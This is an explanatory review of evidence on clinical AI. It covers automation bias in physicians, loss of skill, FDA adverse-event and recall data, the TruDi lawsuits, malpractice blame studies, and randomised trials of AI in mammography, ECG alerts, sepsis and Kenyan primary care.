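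Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell when they saw predictions from systematically biased models. Healthcare Dive reported that explanations, which might have been expected to expose the bias, didn't significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for a system that was mostly right. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when the system also highlighted parts of the image to explain its predictions. The last improvement was not statistically significant. The surgeons also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could have contributed to the gains.

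Explanations may fail partly because software usually produces them after the prediction, and they only approximate the model's calculation. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation can therefore increase doctors' trust without helping them recognise errors.

### A confidence cue

A warning about which answers are doubtful may be more useful than an explanation of every answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a warning on 72 physicians, all trained in using AI. As in the earlier trial, the physicians could consult a language model's recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, for six written cases, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors.

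Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard tests before they began. They then saw an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light next to each recommendation. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging scores from three language models of different families.

Physicians who received the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, so the cue improved their performance overall even if it led some of them to distrust good advice. They received the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating together, so the trial can't show which one made the difference.

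The planted errors may have made the cue look more effective than it would be in practice. Researchers had inserted these errors into ChatGPT's answers, so there was no particular reason to expect the same mistakes from the three other models. A real error might come from a misleading detail in the case or a gap in published evidence, which could lead all four models to the same wrong answer. The light would then be green, and doctors might trust the wrong answer more than they would without the light.

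The trial, reported in a preprint, tested one cue on written cases. Its result is still encouraging because physicians in the earlier trial remained vulnerable after the 20-hour course alone.

### Should the doctor or the machine go first?

Doctors could avoid being influenced by a system if they recorded their own opinion before seeing its advice. The hospital would then have two independent readings, as in the calculation where only 0.5% of patients go undetected.

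When a doctor and an AI system assess each case separately, the hospital may follow up more healthy patients. If each raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, independently of the other, a hospital that follows up every patient flagged by either one will follow up 19% of healthy patients. The hospital can ask another doctor to settle disagreements, but that takes time, and the other doctor may wrongly clear a patient who is ill. The first doctor also has to read every case in full, so the system saves less work.

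Doctors who assess a case before seeing automated advice may also be more likely to ignore good advice. According to Sánchez, Goh and colleagues think the physicians in their trial may have become attached to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial didn't test this.

Evidence on when to give doctors automated advice is mixed. Goh and colleagues note that the effects of older diagnostic software varied with the stage at which doctors used it. They cite a 2015 randomised trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, in which early suggestions made family doctors more accurate with computer-simulated patients. A suggestion made before the doctor settles on a diagnosis can still influence which questions the doctor asks.

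Developers can also change how the doctor and the software work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested collaborative workflows with 70 clinicians, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to reason through a diagnosis with the doctor. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that recent work suggests language models help more when doctors use them in such workflows or after training. Goh and colleagues propose that a model could point out findings that don't fit the doctor's leading diagnosis, giving the doctor something specific to check.

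### Does training protect doctors?

The first trial by Qazi and colleagues did not test whether training helps, because every physician in it had taken the course. The trained physicians still followed planted errors, which is sometimes taken as evidence that training doesn't work, but untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or as many as 25. To measure the benefit of the course, researchers would have to assign physicians at random to take it or not, then give both groups the same flawed advice.

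In the mammography experiment, more experienced doctors were somewhat less swayed by automated suggestions. The experiment compared groups of doctors and did not test the effect of training, but it makes sense that people who can judge an image well on their own depend less on a suggestion.

Dratsch's other proposed safeguards include showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure that doctors feel accountable for their decisions, according to the radiology society RSNA. The confidence cue supports showing probabilities, at least for planted errors. However, probabilities are useful only if they are well calibrated, and doctors who feel accountable may also order more unnecessary tests.

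### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on a system every day may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. The study examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that spots polyps.

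The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups of doctors, so other changes between the periods could have contributed. The later patients may have been younger or healthier, or staff may have been busier. Doctors may also have chosen to use AI for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for the procedures without it.

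The mix of patients would have to change a lot to explain the whole fall in adenoma detection. If doctors found adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients, the share of high-risk patients would have to drop from 42% to 12% to produce these results. The fall also persisted after the researchers adjusted for measured differences (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), though they could not adjust for unmeasured ones.

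A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI over the same six months would have been stronger evidence. If detection fell by a similar amount there, the cause would be something other than AI.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to software also monitoring the screen, in which case a reminder might quickly restore their performance. Three months of follow-up can't show whether the change lasts, and Sánchez's search found no other direct evidence of lost ability.

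Hospitals have to weigh the possible loss of skill against the software's benefit. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that uses AI for every colonoscopy could therefore still find more adenomas overall. Loss of skill would matter most when the software fails or misses a growth that an attentive doctor would have seen, or when a doctor moves to a hospital without it.

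### From written cases to busy wards

Most of these experiments used written cases or test sets with far more wrong advice than a good system would give. Half the recommendations in the trials by Qazi and colleagues contained errors, as did 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment.

The overall effect of flawed advice depends on how often it occurs. If flawed advice lowers doctors' scores by 28 points per case compared with sound advice, and 5% of a real system's advice is flawed, the average loss is 1.4 points. Doctors would still do better on average with the system than without it if sound advice raised their scores by more than 1.4 points. But that average would not be very reassuring if the flawed 5% included the most dangerous cases.

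The loss per flawed case could also differ on a ward. Doctors may become suspicious after seeing many errors, and they might catch fewer mistakes when a system is nearly always right. But they may also take more care with a real patient than with a written case that has no consequences.

Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, other clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts, and the physicians had about ten minutes per case. A doctor on a ward has to question and examine the patient, often while other patients are waiting. Interruptions might make the doctor more likely to accept the system's answer without checking it, or too busy to consult the system at all. But the doctor can also return to the bedside, wait for a test result or ask a colleague, any of which might expose a wrong answer.

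Evidence from real care is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier did little better than chance at identifying from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and the notes showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

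The researchers interpret this as strong evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. It is evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't show whether the doctors would have caught a rare dangerous error. The lack of any difference in diagnosis or treatment could also mean that the doctors ignored good suggestions.

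## Have patients been injured or killed?

Patients have been injured during operations and tests that involved AI, but it is rarely clear that the AI was responsible. Researchers who matched AI devices with reports in the FDA's database of device problems found two deaths up to 2023, with no sign that a device contributed to either. The database is far too incomplete to rule out deaths caused by AI.

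### What it takes to attribute a death

To attribute a death to a clinical AI system, an investigator has to show three things:

1. The system erred, either by giving a wrong result or by missing something it should have flagged.
2. The error changed the patient's care.
3. Different care would probably have saved the patient.

Suppose a sepsis model misses a patient who later dies. If the doctor had already started antibiotics, the missing alert made no difference. If the doctor withheld antibiotics because no alert appeared, the error changed the patient's care, but the infection might have been fatal anyway.

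That last question is hard to settle even with good data. Suppose 30% of such patients die with prompt antibiotics and 40% die with delayed ones. Among 100 patients whose treatment was delayed, 40 die, and about 30 of those would have died in any case. For any one of the 40, the chance that prompt treatment would have saved them is 10 in 40, or 25%. In general:

P(better care would have saved a patient who died) = 1 − (risk of death with better care ÷ risk of death with the care given)

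If better care never kills somebody who would otherwise have survived, the probability that an error caused a particular death is above 50% only if the error more than doubled the risk of death. A model's errors could therefore cause 10 deaths per 100 missed patients even if an investigator couldn't attribute any individual death to the model. Only a comparison between groups of patients would reveal these deaths.

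### Deaths in the FDA's database

Manufacturers have to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the agency publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Manufacturers classed 857 of the reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths.

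Both people who died used Dario, a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. In 2018 a woman reported her husband's death, which turned out to have nothing to do with the meter. In 2019 a man reported the death of another user, who had many health problems, and nothing suggested that the meter was involved. Under FDA rules, a report counts as a death report only if the person making it believes the device caused or may have caused the death, so Babic and colleagues consider both reports misclassified.

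Another analysis, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered devices cleared up to July 2023 and counted 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death. The death may be one of the two Dario cases, since the periods overlap. An adverse event is a bad outcome during or after the use of a product. The product didn't necessarily cause it, as the research protocol *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out.

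It can be hard to decide what counts as an AI error, as in one of the injury reports. In January 2019 a hospital patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, which analyses blood flow to the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow concluded that one of its analysts had made the mistake, not its software. It would therefore be misleading to count the case as a failure of the algorithm, though the distinction makes little difference to the patient, who got a wrong result from the product either way.

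### The TruDi sinus operations

The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its supplier, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described in February 2026 what happened after that change.

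In the three years or so before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In the four years or so after it, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least 10 people. Most of the injuries allegedly occurred because the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Reportedly, one patient leaked spinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. None of the FDA reports has been confirmed.

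The two stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, are suing Acclarent and other companies in Texas. Ralph alleges that TruDi misled her surgeon during an operation in June 2022. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell, according to a fundraising appeal. Fernihough, whose operation was in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent rushed the AI to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't verify these claims, and a court order keeps much of the evidence secret.

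Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the AI made the system less safe. Surgeons may have used TruDi much more after 2021, and publicity or lawsuits may have prompted more reports. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about the same incident.

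Even if TruDi showed an instrument in the wrong place, its AI may not have been at fault. Acclarent described the machine learning as a way to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest path between two points. Most of the injury reports concern instrument position, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. Investigators would need to know what the screen showed, where the instrument was and which part of the software caused any error.

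The surgeon's role is also in question. He performed both operations and received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. The payments don't show that he did anything wrong, but they could affect how much a court would rely on his account.

### Watson for Oncology

There is clear evidence that IBM's Watson for Oncology gave bad advice, but no patient is known to have been harmed by it. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train the system, which recommended cancer treatments to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. According to the documents, part of the problem was that the system had been trained on a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real ones.

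In the best-known example, IBM's Watson recommended that a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding be given a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The man was apparently invented to test the system, so nobody received the drug.

The table compares these cases with the three conditions for attributing harm.

| Case | Did the system err? | Did the error change care? | Would different care have helped? |
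|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of two Dario users | No sign of it | No sign of it | Unknown |
| HeartFlow's wrong result | Yes, but the company attributed it to an analyst | Probably, by delaying treatment | Unknown |
| Strokes after TruDi operations | Alleged, and the company denies it | Alleged | Probably, if the allegations are true |
| Watson's advice on the bleeding patient | Yes | No | No real patient |

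None of them is an established case of serious harm caused by AI, and neither death meets any of the three conditions.

### Why report counts aren't rates

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports filed with the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of 1,357 AI products. At least 115 of the reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

The larger number covers any reported problem with a product that contains AI, including hardware faults. Many reports involve no injury. In at least 16, for example, Medtronic's heart monitors had allegedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, but none mentioned harm to a patient. Medtronic reviewed the 16 episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm.

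The smaller number may overcount AI errors, because a software problem may be an ordinary bug, such as a display fault. It may also leave some out, since a nurse who reports that a monitor missed an abnormal rhythm may not mention software.

Calculating a rate from either number requires knowing how often clinicians used the devices. Suppose one product has 10 reports from 1,000 uses and another has 50 reports from a million. The second has five times as many reports but only one two-hundredth of the rate. *From model failure to system harm*, published in September 2026, concludes that the literature has no estimate of AI-related harm with a proper denominator. It cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm. People are more likely to report a problem if somebody gets hurt, so this doesn't mean that 16% of uses, or even of errors, harm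 a patient.

Two products account for 63% of the 943 reports collected by Babic and colleagues. A system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples accounts for 319, and the Dario meter for 275. Neither is much like a sepsis model or a chest X-ray reader. Their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting than others, and some of the Dario reports turned out to be user errors, such as using expired test strips.

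Many reports lack the details an investigator would need. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 73% didn't say whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Dates and reporters' professions were missing more often than in reports about other devices. Without the location, a researcher can't check whether a model is failing at a particular hospital, as it probably would under distribution shift.

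### Why omissions rarely lead to a report

A missed warning from a risk score is harder to notice than a burn from a device. When a score fails to flag a patient, the staff get no alert. If the patient then gets worse, as many sick patients do, the nurse may have no reason to suspect the software. Researchers at Michigan found how many cases the first Epic sepsis model missed by comparing scores with outcomes across thousands of records, not by reading incident reports.

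Staff are more likely to notice a missing alert if they know it should have appeared. MAUDE has two reports about the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely. Both times, it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither incident seriously harmed a patient, but Babic and colleagues warn that a repeat could be fatal, so a product with only two reports can still have a dangerous fault.

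Many errors also don't fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction. Babic and colleagues point out that if a model predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy, the prediction may still have been reasonable. Poor calibration shows up only across many patients, so there would be no single incident to report.

Doctors may also stop using a bad system without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that physicians find useless and ignore. Its manufacturer hears no complaints, and the FDA cannot distinguish it from a tool that works well.

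Even when staff see harm, they often don't report it. The research protocol *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons, including not connecting the harm with a device and not knowing how to report it. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites data from a US government inspector general that about half of all patient safety events and harms go unreported. The share is probably higher for AI omissions because they are so hard to notice.

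The FDA's system for device reports also wasn't built to cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they are not regulated as medical devices. Most of the severe errors that language models made in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions, which may be among the errors least likely to appear in any database.

### What recalls add

Recalls are better evidence of a fault than individual reports, because a company or regulator has decided that a product needs correcting. But a recall doesn't mean the fault harmed anyone, and companies can often fix the problem without taking the product off the market.

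Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Companies attributed 109 of these recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, the category closest to a wrong answer from an AI model.

The study's best-known figure is that 43% of the recalls (79 of 182) came within a year of clearance. This is a share of recalls, not devices, and one device could have several recalls. Only about 3.4% of all the devices had a recall in their first year.

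Lee and colleagues describe the 43% as roughly double the figure for all devices cleared through the same route. Both figures measure how early recalls came, not how many devices were recalled. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices were new when the study ended in November 2024, and a device on sale for a year can only have had an early recall. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that AI devices had lower rates of recalls and adverse events than other devices cleared through this route. This could mean that AI devices are safer, or that people notice fewer of their errors.

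A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled. Products that combined software with hardware were recalled much more often (12.1%) than software on its own (2.1%). Most risk scores and image readers are software on its own, so their recall rate is probably lower than the overall rate.

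The most common problem among these 43 devices was use in a way the manufacturer hadn't expected, which appeared in the safety records for 12 of them. Software problems appeared in the records for 11, and wrong or unexpected output in the records for 10. Ren and colleagues call use-related problems the most frequent trigger for recalls, but their data only show that devices with such problems were more likely to be recalled.

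Both studies suggest that testing a device on patients' data before it goes on sale makes a recall less likely. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In the later study, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of devices with one. The evidence was weaker after adjustment for other device features. Companies that test their products may also be more careful in other ways.

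### ECRI's rankings and reporting network

ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards, ahead of sudden loss of access to electronic records. In March it ranked the use of AI in diagnosis first on a separate list of patient safety concerns.

These rankings are expert judgements that draw on incident investigations, reporting databases and ECRI's own product tests. ECRI doesn't rank hazards by how many people they have hurt. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI picks the hazards it considers most urgent, which aren't necessarily the most frequent or severe. This is a sensible way to help hospitals prepare, especially when a technology is spreading quickly, but chatbots' top ranking isn't evidence that they have injured more patients than the other hazards.

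ECRI says nobody centrally tracks how often clinical AI gives wrong output or how often that output reaches a patient. In August 2026 it opened its reporting network, which has collected reports of device problems since 1972, to errors and near misses that involve AI. The network accepts reports about any AI tool used in patient care, so it can cover language models that are not medical devices. ECRI also investigates each report and follows up with the person who sent it, which could fill in some details missing from MAUDE. But the network depends on people noticing errors, so it will probably miss most omissions too, and it doesn't track how often clinicians use each tool.

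To support the expansion, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

The survey suggests that such errors do reach patients, but it can't show how often. People who have seen an AI error may have been more likely to respond, and ECRI didn't report how many of the errors caused injury. Respondents had most often encountered scribes, which write up notes from conversations with patients, so some of the errors may have been in notes rather than medical advice. The survey also suggests that even people responsible for safety often couldn't tell whether the AI had been wrong, since 35% were unsure.

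### Who gets the blame?

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI. Both TruDi suits were still under way when Reuters reported on them, so no court had held anyone liable for those injuries. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that most malpractice cases settle out of court. Some disputes over AI may therefore end without a public ruling.

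The TruDi patients are suing companies, but in Britain, current law may leave clinicians responsible for an AI system's mistakes, according to the OECD's *UK Doctors and NHS Face Legal Risks Over AI Errors in Healthcare* (2026). The warning concerned possible future cases, such as a missed tumour or a wrong dose, and didn't identify any patient who had been harmed.

Because there are few verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public how they would assign blame. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two experiments published in 2026. In the first, people held the hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more likely to take legal action, if AI had been involved than if a human doctor had worked alone. The second compared ways for doctors and AI to work together. People blamed the hospital significantly less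 when the doctor had actively combined the AI's output with an independent assessment than when the doctor had a smaller role.

*AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (AJMC, 2026) describes a mock-jury study of an invented case in which AI flagged bleeding in a patient's brain but the radiologist missed it. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury. Mock jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice, with help from AI, than if the radiologist had read it once. In both versions, the AI was right and the patient's injury was the same.

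People in both studies seem to care about how much effort the doctor made. That is a reasonable way to judge a doctor, but it doesn't show which arrangement is safest for patients. The Cambridge researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This might reduce complaints even if doctors keep accepting the AI's output without checking it.

In an earlier experiment with the same brain scan case, the mock-jury researchers found that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for a mistake if the AI had made it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to agree with the AI even when it looks wrong. Correctly overruling the AI brings the radiologist no legal benefit, because there is no injury and no lawsuit.

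## Do patients fare better when these systems are used?

Patients sometimes fare better when these systems are used. In a large Swedish trial, AI helped radiologists find more breast cancers without increasing false alarms, and in a Taiwanese trial, AI alerts based on electrocardiograms reduced deaths. Most other randomised trials have shown improvements in care, such as earlier antibiotics or better notes, but have not shown that patients did better as a result.

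### Breast screening in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). This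 met the trial's test for non-inferiority, meaning AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That claim is too strong. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13. The trial is good evidence that AI didn't make interval cancers much more common, but weak evidence that it made them rarer.

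The evidence that AI helped radiologists find cancers is stronger. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that in earlier analyses of the trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. According to epocrates, standard screening had a sensitivity of 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Combined with the interval cancer rates, these figures imply that screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it, so sensitivity with AI was about 80%.

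Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The published results don't include deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years to measure.

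### Heart tracings and deaths in Taiwan

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues tested a model that uses ECGs to predict which hospital patients are likely to die. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients at two hospitals. When the model rated a patient in the alert group as high-risk, it sent the physician a warning. The model also analyzed the control patients' ECGs, but physicians didn't see those results until the trial was over.

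The researchers ran the model on both groups, which let them compare flagged patients with similar patients whose physicians received no warning. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* gives the death rates.

| Patients | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3.6% died | 4.3% died |
| High-risk patients | 16% died | 23% died |

Overall, the alerts prevented about seven deaths per 1,000 patients over 90 days. Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that nearly all the benefit was among high-risk patients. The researchers had planned before the trial to analyse this group separately, which makes the finding more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. The finding also fits what we would expect if the alerts caused the benefit, since physicians received no warnings about the other patients.

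It is less clear how the alerts saved lives. According to PH-KSP's *A large scale RCT study in Taiwan*, flagged patients received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group, and 0.2% of them died from heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group. That difference accounts for only about two of the seven percentage points by which the death rate fell, so most of the deaths avoided had other causes. The alert may have worked mainly by prompting doctors to look again at very sick patients. If so, the benefit would depend on the care those doctors could then offer, and results might differ at other hospitals.

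Another ECG trial, by Yao and colleagues (2021), measured diagnoses instead of deaths. It enrolled 22,641 American primary care patients and tested a model that detects a weakly pumping heart. Doctors using the AI newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for doctors without it. But *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, by Ong, Johnson and Leeson, pooled trials of AI-read ECGs and found no significant effect on the detection of heart failure (risk ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 2.14).

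### Sepsis alerts and the wider record of trials

Trials of sepsis alerts are few and mostly small. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 emergency patients with sepsis to standard care or to care with an AI alert that also notified a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the control group, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The trial took place at a single hospital and can't show how much of the benefit came from the pharmacist.

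Few trials of medical AI use death as their main outcome. Topol and colleagues reviewed 88 randomised trials shortly before the Taiwanese ECG results appeared, and none used it. Taj and colleagues' review, which covers adult general medicine up to May 2026, includes six randomised trials, and only the Taiwanese one used it.

Trials in intensive care have had similar results. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. In eight trials, the systems improved at least one aspect of care, such as how early staff recognised deterioration, but only two trials reported fewer deaths. Five of the ten tested conventional software rather than AI.

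Ong and colleagues reviewed 31 cardiovascular trials, of which 22 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome and nine showed no significant effect. Most of the benefits were in intermediate measures, such as diagnoses, rather than patients' health. One exception was software that supports decisions based on heart images, which reduced major events such as heart attacks by 26% (95% confidence interval 4% to 42%). However, the reviewers rated the certainty of evidence for every outcome as low or very low, and only seven of the 31 trials had a low risk of bias.

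The share of positive trials can therefore be misleading. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a broader review of 54 randomised trials, classes one as positive because adaptive text messages increased daily steps by 19% among people with diabetes and depression. The extra steps may be worthwhile, but they do not show whether a sepsis alert or a diagnostic chatbot saves lives.

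### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

The best evidence on language models in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. A green signal means no concerns, yellow marks advice the clinician can choose to read, and red opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge.

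*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a rollout in which Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The error rates in the table are calculated from these reductions and from the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

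| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error | about 35% | about 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error | about 57% | about 49% |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Typical time with a clinician | 13.0 minutes | 16.4 minutes |

The difference in how patients felt was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicines they wanted.

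The fall in errors is also uncertain. The raters judged visits from the notes, and clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they recorded rather than what they did. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

OpenAI, which sells the underlying model, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Several of its employees are co-authors. Allocation was random and the raters did not know who had AI, which offers some protection against bias, but researchers with less at stake should confirm a result like this.

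### The independent trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, then followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

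The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

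The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the tool helps. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

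Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians used AI. But the researchers found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use for fever, wrong malaria prescriptions or treatment of high blood pressure. The written plans may have improved more than the care, since clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes.

Clinicians also often disregarded warnings that reviewers considered sound. Reviewers looked at 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28% of cases.

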